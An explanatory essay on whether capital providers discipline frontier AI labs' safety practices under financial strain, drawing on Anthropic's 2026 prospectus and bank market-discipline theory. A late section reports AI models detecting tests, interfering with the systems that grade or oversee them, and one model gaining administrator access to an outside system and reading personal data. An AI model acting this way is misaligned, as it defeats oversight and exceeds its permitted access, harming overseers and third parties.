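# Do Investors, Lenders and Compute Suppliers Discipline the Safety Practices of Frontier AI Developers When Money Is Tight?

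## Who pays for frontier AI, and what discipline would mean

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their work requires enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centers, and a lab whose only revenue comes from AI products cannot yet cover the full cost from sales. The rest has to come from capital providers, which are outside parties that supply a lab with money or computing capacity, such as shareholders, banks, cloud companies and chip makers.

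People who put billions of dollars into a company generally expect some influence over how it runs. With frontier AI, that influence could in principle extend to safety practices, the steps a lab takes to prevent serious harm from its models: testing, security, monitoring, decisions to release or withhold a model, pauses, and the staff and computing power for all of these. Whether it does, and whether it continues to when money is tight, depends a good deal on who pays, for what, and on what terms.

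### Why labs need outside money and computing capacity

Computing capacity, or compute, is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Only $2.38 billion of that spending went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, so most of the spending was on work that would bring returns later, if at all.

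Developers also have to commit to compute before they know how much demand there will be. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring. If it buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. In the third quarter of 2026, it turned out to have bought too little. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that its operating profit of $974 million became a loss mainly because of $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity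 under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation program.

Outside funding comes in several forms, which give the provider quite different rights. In a private share round, a lab sells new shares to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led one such round for Anthropic in February, which raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had raised a further $65 billion by May, at a valuation of around $965 billion.

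Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a March 2026 deal under which Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of them to the chip maker Broadcom to cover quarterly lease payments. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, or invests in, its own customer. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that about $94.3 billion of it is a non-cash charge, which arose because convertible notes and similar instruments gained value along with the company.

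Public shares came last. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its stock market listing had raised about $91.6 billion before fees. It sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing capacity. These companies got Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

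Much of the debt that finances a lab's computing is owed by other companies. Some of these are neoclouds, which rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi* reports that Nscale, a neocloud, agreed in August to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of capacity and expects to spend $21 to 22 billion on computing equipment for it. In a separate $63 billion deal, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. A guarantee from Broadcom will cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

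Finally, labs make compute commitments, which are long-term contracts to buy capacity that they must often pay for whether or not they use it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the prospectus on one of them: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The lab receives no cash under such a contract, but it takes on something close to a debt, because the supplier builds the capacity first and collects payment over years.

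### Anthropic's balance sheet

At 30 September 2026, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly seven times as much. Of those commitments, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, an amount its cash and short-term investments could cover almost twice. The Tech Portal gives all three dollar figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November.

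Both comparisons need some care. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining $680 billion or so looks firm. About half of the full amount is due by the end of 2030 and the rest between 2031 and 2045. A further amendment on 10 November slightly raised both the total, to $900.9 billion, and the first-year figure, to $70.7 billion.

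The October version of the prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. Two Fortune articles published within a day of each other, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), give totals that differ by more than $60 billion.

| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | CNA, 29 September | Six partners, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
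| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion of capacity to start in 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully, 27 October | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, on the October filing | All nine deals named in the filing, including estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, 3 November | Anthropic's own total |

Part of the gap arose because Anthropic's commitments grew between the confidential draft and the October filing. The ceiling on its spending with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, the minimum for Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and the filing added contracts with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. The rest arose because the totals include different items. The seven contracts for which Tom's Hardware gives an amount total about $637 billion, close to Tully's figure, but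 Tom's Hardware also counts an AMD supply deal of at least $20 billion and the Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic's own total is higher, even though it excludes those later Google chips. By subtraction, roughly $250 billion of it must be in contracts that the October filing did not price individually. (The date given for Forlini's $417 billion, the end of 2025, is doubtful because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were only about $55 billion then.) The lower totals are not evidence that Anthropic owes less than it said in November.

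Anthropic is not in financial trouble as of November 2026. Tully estimates that it generated about $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half of the year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The listing and the private sale bring in another $117.6 billion before fees. Added to September's cash, that makes about $249 billion, against $451.6 billion of commitments due before the end of 2030. Customers or new investors have to supply the remaining $200 billion, as well as the money for salaries and all other expenses.

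Revenue from customers, which *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times) puts at an annualised $81 billion in October, might cover Anthropic's compute bills now. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Anthropic will therefore stay solvent only if it keeps growing, and it would still owe most of this money if sales stopped for a long time, for safety or any other reason.

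### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's position is much harder to read. It filed for a listing confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said it would not list in 2026, so there is no public prospectus. The best evidence comes from reports about its fundraising. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) relays accounts in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI cut the target for its latest round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. OpenAI also shares the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The reports suggest that OpenAI needed money and that investors were slower to provide it than the company had hoped, in the same autumn that Anthropic raised ten times as much. They don't establish that OpenAI was about to run out of cash, because a fundraising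 target is a poor measure of how fast a company spends.

Google and Meta, by contrast, pay for most of their AI work with advertising profits. Their AI divisions do not hold funding rounds, and management can continue the work when outside money is scarce. An investor who dislikes how Google tests its models can sell shares in its parent company, Alphabet, but that also means selling a stake in the search business, and Alphabet's share price depends on many things unrelated to AI safety.

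The contrast has weakened, at least for Meta. Ma reports that the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta's credit from stable to negative at the end of October, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about investment plans, and that Meta intended to raise $95 billion in equity. Meta said it had enough money for current needs and wanted to raise more before other companies absorbed what was available. Meta is in a stronger position than OpenAI, but it is no longer independent of the capital markets.

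Google also invests in Anthropic, and its stake was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. It sells Anthropic chips and cloud capacity while competing with it for customers. Amazon and Microsoft have similarly mixed relationships with Anthropic, as Forlini describes. A company can therefore be a capital provider while also having other roles that give it conflicting incentives.

### Market discipline, financial and otherwise

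Market discipline is the pressure that capital providers put on a firm's conduct through monitoring, pricing and withdrawal. Monitoring means finding out what the firm is doing, through audits, reporting duties or a board seat. Pricing means charging more, or paying less for shares, when the provider dislikes what it finds. Withdrawal means selling, refusing to lend again, or ending supply. The channels depend on each other. A provider that finds a problem has little leverage if it can neither reprice nor leave, and without monitoring it will leave too late or for the wrong reasons.

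Long contracts complicate the third channel. From early 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their arrangement on 90 days' notice, but neither side can end the Broadcom leases unless there is a default. Such a lease protects the lab from suddenly losing capacity, but it also removes a threat the supplier might have used.

All three channels can discipline a lab's finances without affecting its safety practices. Broadcom's convertible notes, for example, have a standard interest rate of 9%, which rises to 13%, with conversion into shares at 85% of the market price, if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A safety counterpart would be a loan whose rate rose after a failed security audit. S&P's step against Meta was likewise about cash flow. Financial discipline of labs is common, but it does not show that investors also discipline safety. Evidence of that would be a provider that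 reacted to something about safety, or credibly threatened to, and a lab that changed its practices as a result. It is harder to establish that the provider caused the change, since labs also respond to customers, governments, their own staff and their founders' convictions.

Four questions help to sort the candidates:

1. **Can the provider see the lab's safety practices?** Sales figures and chip deliveries are much easier to check than the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.
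2. **Does it lose money if those practices fail?** Harm that falls on the public, with no effect on the lab's ability to pay, costs a lender nothing.
3. **Can it act?** It needs a vote, a contractual right, or a credible option to leave.
4. **Which way does it push?** A provider with plenty of influence may use it to ask for a faster release.

Nvidia shows why the last question needs asking separately. It holds Anthropic shares, so it stands to lose if an accident destroys the company's value, but it also sells chips and gains when labs train larger models sooner. The size of its investment therefore doesn't show whether it would favour a pause. Its Class N shares give it almost no vote, though its place in the supply chain may give it other leverage.

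"When money is tight" can also mean two things. Funding can become scarce or expensive for a whole sector, or a single firm can run short of cash because the bills falling due exceed what it holds and can raise. There were signs of a sector-wide shortage in autumn 2026. Ma cites the head of technology lending at a large European bank, who told Bloomberg that the bank was nearing the limit of what it could lend to the sector. Bank of America's analysts thought that capital was still ample for borrowers with good credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's backing, so the shortage was selective. Anthropic sold its shares during this period and showed no sign of a cash shortage of its own. Either kind of shortage tends to give more bargaining power to whoever still has money to offer, but it doesn't determine what they will ask for.

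Tight credit can also affect a lab through its suppliers. Even a lab with $131.8 billion in hand can end up short of compute if a company it rents from cannot get a loan. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its compute providers rely on borrowed money, and that if they cannot get it, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." For example, by 12 November Nscale had placed orders for Anthropic's equipment, some of which it could no longer cancel, but it had no binding commitments for the financing that its agreements with Anthropic require.

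## Why capital providers might reward safety, and why distress can reverse it

Much of the theory of market discipline comes from research on banks. Like AI labs, banks run largely on other people's money, and their failures can hurt people who never did business with them, so economists have long asked whether investors can keep banks out of trouble. In *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, Bliss and Flannery (2001) divide that question into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and that the prices of its shares and bonds soon reflect what they know. Influence means that managers respond to a fall in those prices by correcting the cause, which they may not do even when investors monitor the firm well.

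### Noticing a problem and getting it fixed

Earlier research had found plenty of evidence of monitoring, so Bliss and Flannery looked for influence. They studied 107 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1986 to 1998 to see whether managers changed things like dividends after the company's shares or bonds had done badly, and whether such changes tended to raise the price of those securities. The results were weak and mixed. In their least demanding test, which uses only the direction of each effect, managers reacted in a way that helped shareholders in 8 of 36 cases and hurt them in 4. For bondholders, the counts were 8 and 7. They concluded that bank supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to limit the risks banks take.

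In a comment published with the paper, the economist Raghuram Rajan objected that a market with a great deal of influence could produce the same data as a market with none. If discipline works well, managers know what investors would punish and avoid doing it. Prices then move only for reasons outside the managers' control, which leaves them nothing to correct. Later work also found stronger evidence of influence. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) found that bank managers adjust important parts of their strategy after stock prices signal a problem with risk or valuation.

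Rajan's objection applies to labs too. A lab might never consider a reckless release because it knows how its investors would react, and an outsider would see no sign of their influence. But these studies concern a bank's financial condition, which investors care about directly and can follow in quarterly accounts. Safety practices are harder to see, and they matter to most investors only as far as they affect returns. Investors therefore probably have no more influence over a lab's safety than over a bank's solvency.

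Investors can force a firm to act in an emergency. Bliss and Flannery mention Penn Central, an American company that had to file for bankruptcy when lenders refused to renew its short-term loans. But this is a very crude form of influence, and people who hope for market discipline usually mean influence that works before a firm collapses.

### Accidents, customers and creditors who can leave

The simplest reason for capital providers to want safety, even if they don't care about the public, is that an accident could lose them money. A lab whose model contributed to a disaster could lose customers, face lawsuits and see governments take its product off the market. Its shares would fall, and it might stop paying its lenders and suppliers.

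Safety may also help a lab sell its models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. In Tsoy's game-theoretic model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. The firms then bargain with it over the access fee, decide how much safety training to add themselves, and compete for customers.

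Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of safety data that the firm collects and n is the provider's amount, including the safety that the model had to begin with. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, which means that the provider's general data help less than data from the firm's own business. The term b measures how costly the preventable accidents are, β how quickly extra data reduce them, and a covers all costs that more safety data cannot remove. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the provider nothing directly. Its only motive for spending on safety is that a safer model is worth more to the firms, which lets it negotiate a higher fee.

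Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each firm gains partly at its rivals' expense. The provider may spend too little, since it pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. With subscription fees, its share of the benefit equals its bargaining power. If that power and ρ are both one half, and the firms do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms then make up the shortfall, so the final product is just as safe but the safety costs more. The provider's spending also doesn't respond to how costly accidents are for its customers. When the firms do no training themselves, they depend entirely on the provider's safety work.

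This model has no lenders and no firm runs out of cash, but it connects safety with profitability. When running costs rise or the market shrinks, total safety investment falls or stays the same, because extra safety protects fewer sales. Expensive compute could therefore reduce safety spending even at a lab with ample cash. Tsoy finds a similar problem with new legal liability for the provider. It encourages safety if it covers accidents that training can prevent, but if it covers accidents that training can't prevent, it mainly lowers profits, which reduces safety investment. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fee and nothing else changes.

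The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as training data increase. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Adding rival providers lowers fees without changing safety investment, but the model doesn't include a race to release first, which many people expect to be the most damaging form of competition between labs. The model therefore supports only the claim that a lab can profit from safety when accidents would hurt its own customers. A customer has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop another user from building a weapon.

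Creditors have a further reason to pay attention if they can withdraw their money at any time. *The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (Calomiris and Kahn, 1991) explains bank deposits this way, using a banker who might be tempted to run off with the assets. The bank pays whoever comes first, so watching the banker is worth the effort because it lets a depositor get out before the others. If enough depositors leave, the bank has to close before the banker can take what remains. Calomiris made the same point about history in the discussion of Bliss and Flannery's paper, saying that before the United States introduced deposit insurance, banks that lost equity had to respond or lose their deposits, whereas bondholders can't run.

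Frontier labs have few creditors of this kind. The closest example is the agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic, which either side will be able to end on 90 days' notice. Broadcom's leases are the opposite. Funding that creditors can withdraw quickly is also dangerous in itself. Diamond and Rajan (1999), in *A Theory of Bank Capital*, argue that greater uncertainty can make deposits too fragile. Depositors may then run because they expect others to run, and a careful bank can fail along with a careless one.

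### A worked example: test or release

Suppose a lab has finished a model and its owners must decide whether to test it properly before release. If they test it, the lab will be worth 95 for certain. If they release it now, the lab will get to market ahead of a rival and be worth 100, unless a serious accident, which has a probability of 0.1, leaves it worth nothing. These numbers are invented. Everyone cares only about expected money, and the owners have limited liability, so they can lose their stake but no more.

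Without debt, the owners test, because they expect 95 if they do and 0.9 × 100 = 90 if they don't. All the value at risk is theirs, so they have good reason to protect it.

Now suppose the lab owes a lender D. Testing leaves the owners with 95 − D, and releasing without testing leaves them with 0.9 × (100 − D) on average, so they prefer to skip the test when D is more than 50. At a debt of 80, the owners expect 18 from releasing and 15 from testing, while the lender expects 72 if the lab releases and gets 80 if it tests. Testing is better for the owners and lender combined, who get 95 with it and expect 90 without it, but the owners gain from skipping it because the lender bears most of the loss in an accident.

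This is risk shifting, which economists usually trace to *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a general analysis of the costs that arise when the people who run a firm use other people's money. A lender who expects risk shifting will charge more or lend less, so the owners end up paying for it. They therefore have a reason to accept covenants, which are promises in the loan contract that limit what they may do.

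The owners and the lender can also bargain after the debt exists. The lender could offer to reduce the debt from 80 to just under 77 if the lab tests the model. The owners would then get slightly more than 18, and the lender would get nearly 77 instead of an expected 72. Heavy debt therefore doesn't have to lead to an early release. But the bargain works only if the lender can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and it is much harder to arrange with hundreds of bondholders than with one bank.

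Debt overhang, which Myers (1977) described in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, produces the same result even when no one wants to gamble. The test costs 5 and removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, so it is worth 10. If the lab owes 80 and its owners must pay for the test themselves, 8 of the 10 goes to the lender and only 2 to the owners, so they have a reason to skip it. A heavily indebted lab may neglect security upgrades or monitoring for the same reason, even if it is in no hurry to release anything.

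A guarantee weakens the lender's interest in safety. If a stronger company promises to repay the full 80, the lender gets 80 whatever the lab does and has no financial reason to ask about testing. The guarantor bears the expected loss of 8 instead, so it has a reason to monitor the lab. Broadcom is in a similar position because it partly guarantees Anthropic's equipment leases.

Owners may also expect a rescue themselves. State-owned firms in socialist economies paid little attention to losses because they expected the government to cover them, a situation the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a "soft budget constraint". A lab might expect help from a government that considers it strategically important, or from a cloud company that has invested heavily in it. In the example, even debt-free owners release early if they expect a rescue to leave them with more than 50 after an accident.

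Now suppose the lab needs more cash to finish the test, that the cash arrives with probability 0.9, and that the lab closes with nothing if it doesn't. Testing is then worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, against 90 for an immediate release, which needs no new money. Owners without debt will release, and would wait only if they were at least 95% sure of the cash. A lender owed 80 had most wanted the test, but now expects 72 either way and has no preference. A shortage of cash can therefore make a lab less careful even if it owes nothing, and can make its lender less careful too.

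The promise of a rescue after an accident encourages owners to release early, but a firm promise to fund the lab until it finishes testing restores the original choice of 95 against 90. A capital provider with money to spare could make that funding conditional on the test.

Suppose an accident also costs other people 200 and nobody compensates them. Early release now has an expected cost to the public of 20, which lowers its total value from 90 to 70. The capital providers' payoffs don't change, so they make the same choices.

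| Whose payoff | Test first | Release now | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, no debt | 95 | 90 | Test |
| Owners, debt of 50 | 45 | 45 | None |
| Owners, debt of 80 | 15 | 18 | Release |
| Lender owed 80 | 80 | 72 | Test |
| Lender owed 80, full guarantee | 80 | 80 | None |
| Owners, no debt, cash for the test uncertain | 85.5 | 90 | Release |
| Lender owed 80, cash for the test uncertain | 72 | 72 | None |
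| Everyone, including third parties (cash certain) | 95 | 70 | Test |

The most serious theoretical problem for market discipline of safety is that investors leave out harm to third parties even when the lab has no debt and plenty of money. Debt and cash shortages can also turn them against testing that would have paid for itself. Legal liability alone doesn't fix the omission, because after the accident the lab is worth nothing and its owners owe nothing beyond their stake, so the victims have nobody to collect from. A law that made the lab insure the 200 before release would work better, because a fair premium of 20 would reduce the value of releasing early from 90 to 70. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that most risk-management initiatives for general-purpose AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

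Investors who own a little of everything are a partial exception. If the 200 falls on other companies, a pension fund that owns the same percentage of the lab and of those companies bears its share of both, so it would want the test even when the cash is uncertain. But many of the possible victims of an AI disaster are people, and a fund's portfolio doesn't include their losses.

### Selling shares or voting them

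Some investors care about how companies affect other people. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy them, which economists call exit, or keep them and press for change, which is called voice. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare the two for companies that harm outsiders. When concerned investors sell, the share price falls and less concerned investors buy at a discount. Their buying reverses part of the fall, so the company is hurt only by the discount that remains, which makes new capital more expensive. With voice, a shareholder's vote matters only if it decides the outcome, so she weighs her own small share of the lost profit against the whole benefit to the public. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, whereas exit requires almost everyone to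 care a good deal. If most investors are purely selfish, exit is more effective than voice, but neither is likely to be enough.

In the worked example, a shareholder needs little concern for the public to vote for testing. At the debt-free lab that isn't sure of its cash, testing costs the owners 4.5 and saves the public an expected 20. A shareholder with 1% of the votes gives up 0.045, so she would vote for the test if she valued a dollar of harm to strangers at about a quarter of a cent.

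The result assumes that shareholders have a vote, that someone puts the question to them, and that they know enough to answer it. At Anthropic, the chip and cloud companies that bought Class N shares have almost no vote. A lab that is short of cash needs to sell new shares, so investors' exit hurts it more than it would hurt a rich lab. But if safety-minded investors leave, the money for testing becomes less certain, which is what makes the owners release early in the example. Those investors would do better to say clearly that they'll invest if the lab tests.

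### Can a lab afford to want anything besides profit?

A broader argument, common among people who work on AI policy, is that the preferences of individual investors hardly matter because only profit-maximizers can stay at the frontier. Training the best models takes more money than a lab can raise from people who don't expect a return. Large technology companies can pay for it, but they would struggle to justify to their shareholders spending billions on a model that the lab might withhold for the public's sake. They could fund a less cautious lab instead, or build a model themselves. A lab that wants to keep its compute therefore has to act as if it cared only about profit, whatever its founders believe. If it refuses, it falls behind, and its researchers leave for a competitor with more compute. On this view, a charter or an unusual board can survive only until it costs the lab serious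 money.

People who make this argument usually accept that a safe and reliable model is often a better product. They expect labs to keep the safety practices that pay for themselves and drop the others. The worked example leads to the same result when the victims are third parties.

The best reply is that survival doesn't require the highest possible profit. It requires a return good enough that funders won't do better elsewhere. A lab with a scarce product and several suppliers competing to work with it can spend some of its advantage on safety that brings in no revenue, and still be the best investment available. The threat to fund someone else is only as good as the alternatives. Anthropic's suppliers bought its shares without getting a real vote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever supplies the compute dictates the terms. (Suppliers may have other leverage through their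 contracts, and some may not have wanted a vote.)

This reply seems right for a lab that investors are eager to fund, but it depends on the lab having a choice of funders and profit it can give up. When money is tight, the lab has less of both, and the argument about profit-maximizers becomes much more convincing. That argument is also difficult to test, because if a lab delays a release and keeps its funding, a defender can always say that the delay was good for business. A better test would be a precaution that clearly cost the lab money, brought no commercial benefit, and stayed in place while the lab badly needed investors.

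### Predictions for a lab short of cash

The theories disagree about what a shortage of cash does to safety, partly because they assume different things about who funds the lab.

| Theory | What should happen when the lab runs short | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay for safety | If margins fall, the lab spends less on safety, but keeps protections that customers notice | Customers who insist on safety in their contracts |
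| Demandable debt | Creditors watch more closely and leave sooner, mostly over the lab's ability to pay | Long contracts without a right to leave |
| Risk shifting | Owners favour early release and lenders resist | Little debt, or a lender who can check the testing |
| Debt overhang | Owners won't put new money into safety that mainly protects lenders | Lenders who write off debt or share the cost |
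| Soft budget constraint | The lab changes little, because it expects someone else to pay | A credible refusal to rescue it |
| Exit and voice | Sales of shares hurt the lab more; votes can still favour safety | Shares without votes, or buyers who don't care about safety |
| Only profit-maximizers survive | The lab drops safety work that doesn't pay | Several funders competing for the lab |

Risk shifting happens only when owners have little left to lose. In the example, the problem begins only when the debt exceeds half of what the lab could be worth. Compute commitments count partly towards that debt, because suppliers also lose if the lab collapses. But the lab gets computing capacity in return, and suppliers can rent some of it to others, so Anthropic's commitments are not comparable to a bank loan of the same size. The owners of a lab whose shares are worth hundreds of billions of dollars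 have a great deal to lose from an accident, so they should behave more like the debt-free owners in the example.

Such a lab could run short of cash sooner. High valuations can disappear within months, and a lab that expected to pay its bills by selling shares might then have to rush a product to market, even if it had borrowed very little. Other industries have been through more financial crises than AI has, so evidence from them can show how often firms respond this way.

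It probably also matters whether the whole sector is short of money or only one lab. If a single lab runs short, its rivals keep moving, and it may lose customers as well as cash by delaying a release for testing. If funding dries up for everyone, the rivals may have to slow down too, so a lab would lose less by waiting. In the example, the advantage of releasing first might then fall from 100 to, say, 96, and the debt-free owners would be comparing 85.5 from waiting with 86.4 from releasing. They would still release, but only slightly better odds of getting the cash would change their minds.

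## What capital providers can find out about a lab's safety

In the worked example, a lender could reward testing only if it could tell a thorough test from a superficial one. At a real lab, getting that information depends on staff noticing and recording what happens, managers telling investors, and ideally someone outside checking that the managers told the truth. Investors usually worry about the last two steps because they expect managers to know more than they reveal, but at a frontier AI lab the managers may lack the information too.

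### What the lab itself knows

In a confidential draft of its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that models may detect when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A model may also have abilities that nobody discovers until customers are using it and it has caused a serious incident.

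*Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, from International Business Times UK, reports that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models inside or outside the company and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, and AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved too. A good test result can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the test didn't work. Auditors of a company's accounts rarely have this problem, because assets such as inventory don't react to being inspected.

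The company also uses its Claude models to build the next ones. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* describes Claude writing code, running experiments, generating training data and helping to evaluate the safety of later models. Because the indicators that Anthropic tracks can lag, it might notice a large acceleration only after it has happened. Flaws could also pass from one model to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate," according to the filing, which CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a plan to automate AI development, which Anthropic thinks it needs to keep up with its rivals. Funding that plan may make the company's safety harder to check.

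Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more useful than the prospectus for judging the company's reasoning. It breaks the case about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, into numbered claims that a reader can dispute. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would limit the catastrophic harm. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hard to treat as independent given what Anthropic told investors about AI assessors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has questioned the report's methodology.

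### What investors could use in the prospectus

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), the risk section of the prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document. The section's value depends less on its length than on whether its statements would be different if the lab were less careful.

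Most of the statements about catastrophe fail that test. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes the warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the accompanying statement that "there can be no assurance" that efforts to reduce such risks will work. Any frontier lab could make both statements in any year. Buyers also can't act on them, because avoiding the shares wouldn't protect them from extinction, as Mint's *Anthropic isn’t the end of man* points out.

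Other statements are specific enough to act on. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An investor can estimate the cost of a month's delay and ask whether the defences are now adequate, especially since Anthropic warned that it might pause again. The delay shows that the company accepted a real cost for security. It is weaker evidence that the company cares about the public, because the theft of a valuable model would also hurt shareholders.

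The filing also describes how four models got into other organisations' computer systems. An error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the models connected to the internet, and their sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One early model, given an impossible task, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed the system's settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic notified those affected and reported no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. It then suspended some tests and paused its higher-risk training. Investors could ask why nobody stopped the sessions sooner, whether the partner still runs tests for Anthropic, and who would pay for any damage.

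Insurance would probably cover only part of the losses from an AI disaster. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Shareholders and lenders can use this information directly, since uninsured losses may fall on them. It also weakens the case for requiring labs to insure against harm to outsiders, because that works only if some insurer can pay the claims.

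An investor in one lab also depends on how other labs behave. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Wang and Soni mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database, the kind of event that could do this. Anthropic's shareholders have a financial interest in OpenAI's safety but no obvious way to influence it.

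Anthropic was fairly open about commercial pressure. In the draft, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development," and said that new models drive its revenue. It said it believes the market will reward safe AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain. The draft gave no figure for that spending, though Anthropic had separately announced that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. One week can't show a trend, and the figure leaves out staff. An investor would need the same measurement every quarter to find out whether a lab cuts safety when money is tight.

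### Does legal liability make a prospectus more reliable?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates the danger. In his reading, existential risk appears briefly and in the passive voice, and Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Mint counts three mentions of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus and 22 of national security.

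Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, also objects that Anthropic presents each harm as a risk to itself and doesn't count the harm its products could do to everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement", in which the company would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. His criticism fits the theory well, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares and so contains little about the losses that the owners in the worked example ignored.

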